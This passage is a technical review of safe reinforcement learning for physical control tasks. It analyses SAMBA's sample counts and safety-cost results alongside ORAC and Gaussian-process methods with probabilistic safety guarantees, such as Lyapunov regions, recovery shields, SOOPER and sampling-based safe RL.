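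Cowen-Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that exploring near familiar data can be too cautious and can hinder learning the task. Their example is a humanoid robot that has to learn to stand, then walk and eventually run. Data collected while standing contain little information about running, so the robot may need to explore far beyond the data it has. They left this problem to future work.

Several later methods also seek out uncertainty but handle safety with a separate mechanism. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) collects data where uncertainty exceeds a tolerance, but runs only policies that are safe under pessimistic assumptions about the dynamics. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) adds a safety layer to a variance-seeking controller. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric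 Features* (2026), a planner maximises the sum of the GP's standard deviations along a trajectory, subject to hard limits on states and actions.

This division lets the machine approach the edge of the safe region, where it often has the most to learn. However, the safety mechanism then needs the stronger assumptions that SAMBA was designed to avoid, such as a known set of safe states.

### Optimism under a risk limit

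McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take almost the opposite approach to SAMBA. They argue that learners with a CVaR limit often explore too little and settle on poor policies. Their method, ORAC, encourages exploration by estimating the outcomes of uncertain actions optimistically. It is model-free and extends Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which limits the CVaR of the total safety cost.

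ORAC trains several critics for reward and several for cost. Where the critics disagree, it assumes that the reward is higher than their average and the cost lower:

$$\hat Q_R=\bar Q_R+\beta_R\,s_R,\qquad \hat q_C=\bar q_C-\beta_C\,s_C .$$

The bars mark averages over the critics, $s_R$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations between them, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ set the degree of optimism. ORAC applies the second formula to each quantile of the predicted cost distribution and then averages the worst quantiles to get an optimistic CVaR, $\hat Q_C$. While collecting data, it shifts each action in the direction that increases

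$$\hat Q_R-\bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C,\qquad \bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-(c-\hat Q_C)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost limit and $\lambda$ the learned multiplier. Suppose the limit is 10, $\lambda$ is 3 and the critics' average estimate of an action's CVaR is 12. If optimism lowers this estimate to 8, the weight on cost drops to 1. Without optimism it would have been 5. ORAC keeps the shifted actions fairly close to the original policy and phases the shift out during training.

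McCarthy and colleagues first tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long route always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, so it meets the limit when the limit applies to the mean, but not when it applies to the worst 5% of outcomes, as the CVaR limit does. The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the long route, which is the right choice under the CVaR limit.

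| Chance of a guard | Limit on the mean | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

When WCSAC failed, it got stuck and took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that it overestimated the cost of the long route and stopped exploring it. SAMBA's caution could cause the same kind of failure. They had also placed a small bonus along the long route to encourage exploration, which gave even ORAC some help.

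The advantage was smaller on harder tasks. In two simulated navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a goal or press the right button without touching obstacles. The constraint limited the average cost over the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes to 10.

| Task and share of episodes | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
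| Goal, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Button, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Button, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Every difference between the two methods is smaller than the spread between training runs. In a third test, the policy controlled a building's temperature and energy use during occasional power cuts. ORAC's average reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and both met the limit on the worst 5% of episodes.

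ORAC's results also depend on how optimistic it is. On the button task with a limit on the worst half of outcomes, the chosen settings of $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ gave a CVaR of 9.6. McCarthy and colleagues tried four other settings, and all exceeded the limit, with CVaRs from 10.3 to 14.3.

ORAC is designed to produce a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration. Training took up to 500,000 steps in the maze and 5 million in the navigation tasks, all in simulation, where a collision does no harm. On a real pendulum beside a glass vase, ORAC could break the vase before its critics learned that the band was dangerous, because it assumes a low cost wherever their estimates differ.

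## SAMBA's experiments: counting samples and violations together

Every time step on a real machine provides one sample and is also one more chance for something to go wrong. The total safety cost of learning is therefore a product,

$$L_{\text{train}}=N\,\bar l,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\bar l$ is the average safety cost per sample. A method can reduce the total by learning from fewer samples or by behaving more safely while it collects them. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report $N$ and $L_{\text{train}}$ for SAMBA and ten other learners, so anyone can work out $\bar l$ by division.

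### The tasks and the other learners

The experiments used five simulated tasks, each with one unsafe region:

- **Pendulum.** The forbidden band lies between 20 and 30 degrees, as in the earlier examples.
- **Double pendulum on a cart.** The unsafe region is again a part of the state space.
- **Robot arm.** The arm has to move its gripper to a point in space. The unsafe region is centred halfway between the start and the goal.
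- **Car and point robot.** These two tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. The robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (3, 3), with a circular hazard of radius 0.5 halfway along.

Five of the other learners are model-free. TRPO and PPO have no safety limit. CPO limits the average safety cost, as do STRPO and SPPO, which are versions of TRPO and PPO with this limit added. PlaNet and MBPO learn a neural-network model of the dynamics and have no safety limit. A variant called "PlaNet w RS" probably uses reward shaping, which would mean adding a safety penalty to the reward.

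The most informative comparison is with PPILCO, which Cowen-Rivers and colleagues built themselves. It has PILCO's two loops and GP model, but it samples trajectories instead of using moment matching and trains a neural-network policy with PPO-style updates. PPILCO is therefore SAMBA without the safety limit or the exploration score. The tenth learner keeps SAMBA's safety limit and omits only the exploration score.

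PPILCO's results are weak evidence about the original PILCO. PPILCO used 2,000 samples on the pendulum, whereas PILCO learned the simulated cart-pole, a harder system, from about 150 to 200. The time steps and stopping rules differed, but PILCO's exact gradients may well use scarce data better. The experiments also did not include SafePen, so they cannot show whether limiting CVaR works better than limiting the probability of a violation.

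Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained each learner with five random seeds, then ran each finished policy for 10,000 steps per seed. The evaluation figures below are averages over the seeds.

### Results on the pendulum

| Learner | Safety limit | Samples | Training cost | Cost per sample | Violations in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | None | 1,000,000 | 109,000 | 0.109 | 4,300 |
| PPO | None | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 0.081 | 3,600 |
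| CPO | Mean | 1,000,000 | 61,000 | 0.061 | 4,700 |
| STRPO | Mean | 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 0.033 | 2,000 |
| SPPO | Mean | 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 0.067 | 1,700 |
| PlaNet | None | 100,000 | 58,000 | 0.58 | 4,500 |
| PlaNet w RS | Probably a penalty | 100,000 | 52,000 | 0.52 | 3,500 |
| MBPO | None | 90,000 | 50,000 | 0.56 | 4,300 |
| PPILCO | None | 2,000 | 40 | 0.020 | 2,800 |
| SAMBA without exploration score | CVaR | 1,800 | 20 | 0.011 | 1,700 |
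| SAMBA | CVaR | 1,600 | 10 | 0.006 | 1,500 |

PlaNet used a tenth as many samples as STRPO, but its training cost was higher because it incurred about 18 times as much cost per sample. Learning from fewer samples therefore does not make training safer if the agent spends a larger share of its time in unsafe states.

SAMBA did well on both factors. Its total training cost was 10, compared with 67,000 for SPPO and 33,000 for STRPO, which had the lowest total of the model-free learners.

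The training column lists safety cost rather than violations, and the pendulum's cost region is ten times as wide as the forbidden band. The total cost still limits how many violations there could have been. If the cost reaches 1 in the middle of the band, each time step inside the band adds at least 0.9, so a total of 10 allows at most 11 violations. The published total has only one significant digit, so the actual total could be as high as 15, which would allow 16 violations.

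The abstract of the 2022 paper claims "orders of magnitude reductions in samples and violations". The tables support this for samples, but for violations they give only the evaluation counts, in which SAMBA had 12% to 20% fewer than SPPO on the first three tasks. A large reduction in training violations is likely, given the ceiling of 16, but SPPO's count is unknown because some of its 67,000 could have come from the outer part of the cost region.

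### How much each factor contributed

The next table divides SPPO's figures by SAMBA's. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Task | Training cost, SPPO | Training cost, SAMBA | Ratio of samples | Ratio of cost per sample | Ratio of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 67,000 | 10 | 625 | 11 | 6,700 |
| Double pendulum | 65,000 | 52 | 200 | 6.3 | 1,250 |
| Robot arm | 296,000 | 210 | 200 | 7.0 | 1,410 |
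| Car | 66,000 | 10 | 1,667 | 4.0 | 6,600 |
| Point robot | 10,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.125 | 250 |

On every task, most of SAMBA's reduction in total safety cost came from using fewer samples, and on the point robot all of it did. SAMBA's safety cost per sample there was 0.08, eight times SPPO's 0.01, but it used only 500 samples instead of a million.

That comparison is a little unfair to SAMBA. SPPO's average covers a million steps, and it may already have had a good policy in many of them. SAMBA was still learning during all 500 of its steps.

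The sample ratios have a similar problem. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues stopped every model-free learner at a million samples, regardless of performance, and do not report how many samples each method needed to reach a given level of performance. If SPPO's pendulum policy had stopped improving after 200,000 samples, the ratio calculated at that point would be 125 instead of 625. SAMBA would still be far ahead, but the figure of "600 times fewer samples" depends partly on when the experimenters chose to stop.

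A comparison with other model-based learners avoids the million-sample cut-off. On the double pendulum, PlaNet w RS used 40,000 samples and had a training cost of 1,400. SAMBA used 8 times fewer samples, and its cost per sample was about 3.4 times lower, so its total cost was about 27 times lower. On the robot arm, PlaNet w RS diverged and gave no result.

### Is a low cost per sample a sign of caution?

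SAMBA's safety limit and exploration score account for only part of the 11-fold difference in cost per sample between SPPO and SAMBA on the pendulum. PPILCO, which has no safety limit, had a cost per sample of 0.020, compared with 0.067 for SPPO. That is a factor of about 3.4 without SAMBA's two additions, which account for the remaining factor of about 3.2.

The finished policies also incur a higher safety cost per step than they did during training. In evaluation, SAMBA's pendulum policy accumulated a safety cost of 2,000 over 10,000 steps, or 0.2 per step, which is 32 times its training average of 0.006. On the other four tasks, the cost per step in evaluation was between about 2 and 13 times the training average.

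Cowen-Rivers and colleagues do not discuss this, but the layout of the tasks suggests a reason. In three of them, the hazard lies between the start and the goal, so a robot that has not yet learned to reach the goal may never come near the hazard. In the pendulum task, early policies mostly leave the pendulum hanging, far from the forbidden band. If the angles are measured from upright, as is usual for this simulated pendulum, the upright position lies inside the cost region, so a policy that does the task well must incur cost. A short training run with mostly unskilled policies can therefore have a low cost per sample without any caution.

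The final policy soon matters more than the learning process if a machine will work for a long time after training. The table assumes that each pendulum policy keeps the same cost per step as in the evaluation.

| Steps after training | Total cost, SPPO | Total cost, SAMBA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67,000 | 10 | 6,700 |
| 10,000 | 69,400 | 2,010 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 307,000 | 200,010 | 1.5 |

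### Fifteen violations in every hundred steps

SAMBA's final pendulum policy had about 1,500 violations in 10,000 evaluation steps, so the pendulum was in the forbidden band 15% of the time. The figures were 17% for SPPO and 28% for PPILCO. SAMBA's violation rate on its other tasks ranged from 8.5% on the double pendulum to 13% on the two Safety Gym tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of "safe". Cowen-Rivers and colleagues reply that they define safety by a CVaR limit, which allows some violations, and that none of the other methods avoided violations entirely either. Both points are correct, but they checked the CVaR limit on the other four tasks and published no check for the pendulum, so readers cannot tell whether this policy was safe even by their own definition.

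The 15% may overstate the share of violations in use. The simulation ended a pendulum trajectory once the pendulum was stable, so the 10,000 steps probably consist largely of swing-ups. If the pendulum then stayed balanced for an hour, the share of violations would be much lower.

The total also doesn't show how the violations were distributed across trajectories. Over 100 trajectories of the maximum 100 steps, a policy that spent 15 steps in the band on every trajectory would have 1,500 violations. So would a policy that spent 75 steps there on every fifth trajectory and none on the rest. If entering the band meant breaking a glass vase, the first policy would break it on every trajectory and the second on one in five. SafePen's junction experiments counted collisions per trial, which is the more useful figure for this kind of harm.

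### What the safety limit and the exploration score each added

Starting from PPILCO, one can add the CVaR limit and then the exploration score, which gives the full SAMBA method.

| Task | Training cost: PPILCO | With CVaR limit | SAMBA | Violations in evaluation: PPILCO | With CVaR limit | SAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Double pendulum | 97 | 62 | 52 | 7,100 | 1,200 | 850 |
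| Robot arm | 490 | 380 | 210 | 1,900 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Car | 470 | 130 | 10 | 7,400 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Point robot | 310 | 560 | 40 | 5,400 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

Most of the final policy's gain in safety came from the CVaR limit. On the double pendulum, the limit cut violations from 7,100 to 1,200, and the exploration score then removed another 350.

The exploration score had its largest effect on the training cost, especially on the two Safety Gym tasks, where the cost fell 13-fold and 14-fold. On the double pendulum, the cost per sample stayed at about 0.010, and the whole reduction came from using 5,000 samples instead of 6,000. On the robot arm, the number of samples was the same but the cost per sample fell, as expected from a score that keeps the robot near familiar states.

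The point robot is the odd case because adding the CVaR limit to PPILCO raised the training cost from 310 to 560, even though the number of samples fell from 8,000 to 700. The cost per sample was 0.8, about 20 times PPILCO's. A bad run with one of the five seeds might explain much of the increase, but the tables don't give the spread between seeds. The 14-fold benefit of the exploration score on this task depends on this unusually high training cost.

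Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also tried the exploration score without the CVaR limit. They say that this version performed very similarly to PPILCO. If so, the score does little for safety by itself, which fits a design that relies on the CVaR limit to keep most of the data safe. They leave out the numbers, though, so readers can't check whether the score sometimes leads an unconstrained learner back into danger.

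Two other tests are missing. One would replace the CVaR limit with a limit on the mean and keep everything else the same. Without it, we know that SAMBA benefits from a safety limit, but not whether limiting the tail in particular helps. The other would use entropy as the exploration score during learning. The maps of the pendulum's state space suggest that entropy would be more dangerous, but the learner was never run with it.

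### Did the policies meet their limits?

On the four tasks other than the simple pendulum, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues checked whether each finished policy kept the mean and the CVaR of its safety cost within a limit.

| Task | Limit | SAMBA | SAMBA without exploration score | SPPO | STRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.25 | Both | Neither | Mean only | Mean only | Neither |
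| Robot arm | 0.75 | Both | Mean only | Both | Mean only | Neither |
| Car | 5 | Both | Both | Neither | Mean only | Mean only |
| Point robot | 10 | Both | Mean only | Both | Both | Mean only |

SAMBA was the only method that met both the mean and CVaR limits on all four tasks, which is the best evidence that it works as designed. SPPO only tries to limit the mean, so its CVaR failures are unsurprising, though it still met the CVaR limit on two tasks. CPO failed to meet even the mean limit on two tasks, which surprised Cowen-Rivers and colleagues.

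Reporting only pass or fail exaggerates the difference between some policies with similar safety costs. On the double pendulum, STRPO met the limit on mean safety cost, with quartiles of 0.23, 0.26 and 0.33. SAMBA without the exploration score did not meet it, with quartiles of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.31.

The tables include neither the CVaR values nor the exact risk level $\alpha$. They stop at the upper quartile, the level that three-quarters of the costs stay below. If $\alpha$ was 0.75 or higher, the CVaR is an average over the outcomes that the tables omit.

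### The price in task performance

All the policies in this check solved their tasks, meaning they reached the target, but some performed better than others. The tables label the performance measure as a cost, but the captions describe it as a return, and the numbers make sense only if higher is better.

| Learner | Return, double pendulum | Return, robot arm | Median safety cost, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
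| PPO | −19 | −0.26 | 1.26 |
| PPILCO | −21 | −0.36 | 1.22 |
| SAMBA without exploration score | −25 | −0.57 | 0.75 |
| SPPO | −27 | −1.51 | 0.43 |
| SAMBA | −27 | −2.27 | 0.05 |

On the double pendulum, SAMBA performed somewhat worse than PPILCO and matched SPPO. On the robot arm, it had the lowest return of any method, about four times worse than without the exploration score, but the median safety cost fell from 0.75 to 0.05.

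Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the machine. The limit was 0.75, so SAMBA's arm was far safer than the user had asked for, but it performed worse as a result. A method that came closer to the limit might have reached the target faster. On the point robot, SAMBA's safety did not reduce its performance, and its return of 0.58 was the second highest of the eleven.

### Some figures that should not be there

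Several evaluation results for the Safety Gym tasks are identical to results for other tasks. On the car, CPO, STRPO, SPPO and MBPO have the same violations and safety cost as on the pendulum, to every published digit. On the point robot, CPO, STRPO and SPPO have the same figures as on the double pendulum.

Different robots are very unlikely to produce seven such matches. The first version of the paper, which Cowen-Rivers and colleagues released in 2020, had only the pendulum, the double pendulum and the arm, so someone may have copied the old rows when adding the two new tasks and not replaced all the numbers. SPPO's other results on the car also suggest an error of this kind. Its median safety cost was 7.8, the same as PPO's, yet its reported total evaluation cost was less than a quarter of PPO's.

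The training figures for these methods differ between tasks, so the decomposition of the training cost does not depend on the suspect rows. But the evaluation on the two Safety Gym tasks does not show how SAMBA's final policies compare with the constrained model-free ones. For the same reason, the paper's significance tests on these columns are weak evidence.

The results on the other three tasks look more reliable. The 2020 version used three seeds instead of five, and its figures were close to the later ones. SPPO's training cost on the pendulum went from 65,000 in the 2020 version to 67,000 in the later one, and SAMBA's on the arm went from 230 to 210.

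### From the simulator to a real machine

Neither version of the paper tests SAMBA on a real machine. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues list real robots as future work. In a simulator, the state is available without sensor delays, and the machine does not wear out or change between trials.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also made the Safety Gym tasks easier. They reduced the observations to seven numbers, partly to make the dynamics easier for a GP to learn, and removed every obstacle except the hazard. The start, goal and hazard were always in the same places, so the policy could learn one fixed detour and did not need to detect the hazard. Ignoring the robot's size, the shortest safe path around the circular hazard is only about 3% longer than the straight line through it.

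SAMBA's results don't show whether a policy can recognise a danger it has not met before, which a cluttered room would test.

The reported totals also leave out tuning. Besides the random search for the safety limit, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tried five values of the discount factor. In a simulator this takes only computing time, and not much, since they report under 12 hours per run on one graphics card. On a real pendulum, every setting tried would need its own training run. Twenty runs like the published one would take 32,000 samples and incur a safety cost of 200, and probably a higher one, because some of the rejected settings would have been less safe.

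### Code and reproduction

In their 2022 paper, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say they are working on releasing SAMBA's code. The code is not in a copy of their laboratory's public collection, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab's *Bayesian Optimization, Reinforcement Learning, & Generative Model Research*, but that copy includes code for two later safety methods from 2022, Sauté and Simmer. Sauté adds the remaining safety allowance to the state, much as Chow and colleagues did, and Simmer changes that allowance gradually during training.

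There also seems to be no published reproduction of SAMBA by another group. Someone could rebuild most of the method from the hyperparameters in the appendix, but the repeated rows would be hard to check without the original logs, which were not released. By contrast, *Source code for the publication* (2025), which accompanies a paper on probabilistically safe model-based reinforcement learning, contains both the programs and the simulation results.

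### What a fair report would include

Reporting both samples and total safety cost would improve many studies of safe learning. A user deciding whether to try a method like SAMBA on a real machine would also need the following figures.

| Figure | Why it matters | Given for SAMBA? |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | The first one may break the vase | No, only safety cost |
| Trajectories with at least one violation | Separates many brief crossings from a few long ones | No |
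| Cost of the worst trajectory, and the CVaR itself | A tail limit is about the tail | No, only pass or fail |
| Samples and cost when each method first reaches a set performance | Removes the effect of an arbitrary stopping point | No |
| Results for each seed | Five averages can hide one disaster | No |
| Samples and violations from tuning | The machine suffers these too | No |
| How often real outcomes fall within the model's predicted range | The safety limit holds only inside the model | No, only plots |

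For the last of these, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues plotted three sampled trajectories from each GP next to a real one and noted many similarities. The plots show roughly how good the predictions are, but not whether events predicted with 5% probability happen 5% of the time. Some GP studies from 2026 report such a check.

Training violations matter even more for methods designed to be safe from the first step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, aims to satisfy its constraints throughout learning by enforcing them on several plausible versions of the dynamics at once. Comparing only the final policies would miss the main difference between such a method and SAMBA.

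The number of trials limits what we can conclude from any of these figures. Ten thousand evaluation steps make about 100 full-length pendulum trajectories. Even if a policy completed all 100 without a violation, its true violation rate could be as high as 3% per trajectory. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 trajectories without a violation.

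## High-probability safety guarantees with Gaussian process models, 2017 to 2026

SAMBA starts with a random policy and allows some violations while it learns. Another line of research develops methods with proofs that, with high probability, the real machine stays within its limits throughout learning, including on the first trial. The proofs rely on assumptions, usually that a safe initial controller is available and that there is a known bound on how complicated the dynamics can be.

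### A band that holds everywhere at once

The central tool is a band around the GP's mean that contains the true function $f$ at every input:

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for all }x,$$

where $x$ stands for state and action together. An ordinary 95% interval, with $\beta=1.96$, is meant to hold at one input chosen in advance. A learner compares predictions at thousands of inputs and may pick the ones where the model is too optimistic, so it needs a band that holds at all of them. This requires a larger $\beta$.

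*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a standard formula:

$$\beta=B+\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_n+1+\ln\frac{d}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $\delta$ is the probability that the band fails, and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ samples could give about the function. The number $B$ is an upper limit on the function's norm under the chosen kernel. This norm measures how complicated the function is. It is large for tall or quickly changing functions and infinite for functions too rough for the kernel.

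In the earlier example with one observation at 0 and a length-scale of 1, $\gamma_1$ is 1.2. With $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is 4.2. At $x=1$ the band extends 3.4 on either side of the mean, compared with 1.6 for the ordinary 95% interval.

### Why the band's width is partly a guess

Samples can show that a proposed bound $B$ is too small, but never that it is large enough, because the function may be much more complicated where there are no samples. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, suggest overestimating such bounds when prior knowledge is lacking, which keeps the machine safe but slows exploration.

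The right value of $B$ also depends on the length-scale. Suppose the true function is a bump $\exp(-x^2/2s^2)$ with height 1 and width $s$. Under a squared exponential kernel with signal variance 1 and length-scale $\ell$, its squared norm is

$$\frac{s^2}{\ell\sqrt{2s^2-\ell^2}}\quad\text{if } s>\ell/\sqrt2,$$

and infinite otherwise. With $\ell=1$, a bump of width 1 has a norm of 1 and a bump of width 0.71 has a norm of 2.4. At a width of 0.70 the norm is infinite, so the proof fails for every choice of $B$. A length-scale about 40% too long is enough to cause this. A sudden change in the dynamics, such as a mechanical stop, has an infinite norm at any length-scale.

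A wrong length-scale does the most damage away from the data. Suppose the true function comes from a GP with a length-scale of 0.3, but the model assumes 3. After the single observation, the model's mean at $x=1$ is 0.86 and its standard deviation is 0.43. An interval of two standard deviations, from 0 to 1.72, should contain the true value about 95% of the time but does so only about 46% of the time, so assuming too long a length-scale is dangerous. If the two length-scales are swapped, the interval contains the true value more than 99% of the time, but it is so wide that the learner treats well-understood states as unknown and learns slowly.

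### Safe regions and guaranteed returns

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, combined the Gaussian process model's confidence band with a Lyapunov function $V(x)$. This function behaves like the energy of a machine with friction, which is zero at rest and otherwise falls at every step. If $V$ falls from every state in the region where $V(x)\le c$, the machine cannot leave that region. The exact next state is unknown, so the method requires $V$ to fall even for the worst next state in the band. New data narrow the band, so more states pass this test and the region can grow.

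Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, point out two practical drawbacks of the method: it needs someone to reset the machine at every time step, and it divides the state space into a grid, which becomes unmanageable in many dimensions.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) had the machine plan several steps ahead instead. Every plan must end in a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe. The machine carries out the first action, then plans again. If it finds no valid new plan, it follows the rest of the old one to the safe region. This method needs no grid, but the machine has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the region of predicted states widens the further ahead it plans.

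Both methods need a safe controller before learning begins. A hanging pendulum is safe if the controller does nothing, but a drone in flight has no such resting state, so someone has to design a controller that can at least hover.

### Checking the intervals as well as the violations

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, from May 2026, develops the Lyapunov approach. Engineers supply a linear approximation of the machine, $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices, and a controller that stabilises it. A GP learns the remaining part of the dynamics. At each step, the method picks the action closest to the known controller's that satisfies

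$$\nabla V(x)^\top\big(Ax+Bu+\mu(x)\big)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla V(x)\|+\lambda V(x)\le0 .$$

The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, the second allows for the worst error in the band, and the third sets a minimum rate of decrease. Since the condition covers only the next step, uncertainty does not build up over a long plan. If no action satisfies the condition, the controller relaxes it at a penalty, and the guarantee no longer applies.

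The first test used a simulated system with two state dimensions, in which the unknown part was the square of the velocity. The system left its permitted region without the safety condition but had no violations in 12 rounds of exploration with it. Over those rounds, the data grew from 100 to 3,400 samples and the certified region grew by 28%.

During the first three rounds, however, only 37% of the test points lay within the model's 95% intervals. From the fourth round, all of them did. The system stayed safe in those early rounds even though its intervals were badly wrong, probably because the controller stayed close to one that was already stable. The absence of safety violations therefore does not confirm that the intervals are correct.

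The study also fitted different kernels to the same data:

| Kernel | Typical prediction error | Coverage of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.23 | 34% |
| Matérn 5/2 (allows rougher functions) | 0.38 | 74.5% |
| Matérn 3/2 (rougher still) | 0.84 | 27% |
| Quadratic polynomial (the true form) | 0.00 | 100% |

The squared exponential kernel predicted fairly well, accounting for 91% of the variation, but its intervals missed the true value two times out of three. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have to be about 4.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Low prediction error is therefore not enough reason to trust a safety check.

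The second test was a simulation of three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without the safety condition, but there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds when it was applied. The choice of kernel mattered here too, since the squared exponential kernel's intervals covered 54% of the test points for the second tank, compared with 94% and nearly 100% for the two Matérn kernels.

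The method includes a correction that multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, chosen so that 95% of a held-out data set falls inside the intervals. This is a sensible precaution, but the held-out data come from states the machine has visited, so they cannot be used to determine how wide the intervals should be at forbidden angles that a pendulum has so far avoided.

### A backup controller for every action

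A shield checks each action just before the machine takes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, from February 2026, builds one out of PILCO's predictions. A neural network trained inside the GP model proposes an action. The shield then works as follows:

1. Predict the next state if the machine takes the proposed action.
2. Predict the following states if a simple linear backup controller takes over, using moment matching.
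3. Draw an ellipsoid around each predicted state that is meant to contain nearly all of its probability.
4. Allow the action if every ellipsoid is safe and the last one lies in a region that the backup controller never leaves. Otherwise let the backup controller act.

If an action fails the check, the backup controller can still return the system to safety, because the previous action passed. The small risks at each step add up, so with a tolerance of 0.01% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout a 1,000-step trial is 90%.

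The proof assumes that the GP's error bars are correct and that the predicted states are close to Gaussian. On one obstacle-avoidance task, sampled states failed a statistical test for Gaussian shape at 13 of 21 time steps, though the departures were small. The ellipsoids are sized with a formula for a single variable, so with four state dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01%, about 0.8% of a Gaussian's probability lies outside the ellipsoid. The chance of crossing one straight limit, such as a maximum angle, is still at most 0.01% at each step, but the chances add up when there are limits on several sides.

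A more demanding assumption is that the user already has the backup controller and the region that the machine never leaves under that controller. The standard way to compute this region uses a model of the dynamics, so someone must know how the machine behaves near its resting point.

The paper compares the shield with CPO on ten simulated tasks. Four of them show the range of results at the end of training:

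| Task | Return, shield | Return, CPO | Safe, shield | Safe, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 152.0 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | −30.4 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 15.3 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,005 | 100% | 97.6% |

The shield had perfect final safety on all ten tasks, but on the cart-pole it gave up most of the return to achieve this. Violations occurred early in training, before the GP's error bars were accurate. The proof excludes this period by assuming an accurate model, even though objects near the pendulum would be most at risk then.

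The hopping robot has 11 state dimensions, the most of any GP system in this group, but the shield overrode the neural network at every step. The robot earned its score by staying upright under the backup controller and did not learn to hop. The test shows that a good backup controller can keep a complex machine safe, but it does not show that the GP can extend the range of safe behaviour in 11 dimensions.

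### Where a safe starting policy comes from

Wendl and colleagues describe two ways to obtain the safe policy that these methods require. If engineers can bound the difference between a simulator and the real machine, they can train a policy that stays safe under all the dynamics within that bound. They can also fit a model to past recordings and penalise policies that leave the recorded states. Either policy is likely to be cautious and may do the task badly.

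Their method, SOOPER, uses this cautious policy as a fallback. At each step, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes the new policy's proposed action and then switches to the cautious policy. The machine takes the proposed action if the total is below the budget and otherwise follows the cautious policy. For example, if the budget is 10 and the machine has already used 4, SOOPER allows an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 but not 7.

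The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated trajectory ends as soon as the cautious fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. Training therefore favors avoiding the fallback whenever the new policy can do better. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard algorithms can solve.

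The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for model uncertainty. The weight required by the proof is

$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt d)\,\beta}{\sigma_w},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the system noise and $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost and the kernel's maximum value. For a pendulum with $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=4$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the weight is about 9,600. A model standard deviation of only 0.001 would then add almost 10 to the estimated cost of each step. A learner that used this value would rarely leave the cautious policy, so anyone who wants faster learning has a strong incentive to choose a smaller one and give up the proof.

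### Safety under every sampled model

It is hard to find the worst function in a band, because there are infinitely many. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL), also from May 2026, checks a finite number of them:

1. Draw $M$ complete dynamics functions from the GP before it sees any data.
2. After each trial, refit the GP and clip every function so that it stays inside the band.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the average safety cost under a tightened limit in all $M$ functions.
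4. Require the policy to pass through states that are uncertain enough to be informative, and run it.
5. Stop when no safe policy is informative enough.

Each function stays the same for a whole trajectory, so the method allows for errors that persist from step to step. The information requirement has no effect when the best policy already explores enough. Unlike SAMBA, SBSRL therefore does not need to balance reward against an exploration bonus.

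For the proof, at least one of the sampled functions has to be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. The number of functions this takes is

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

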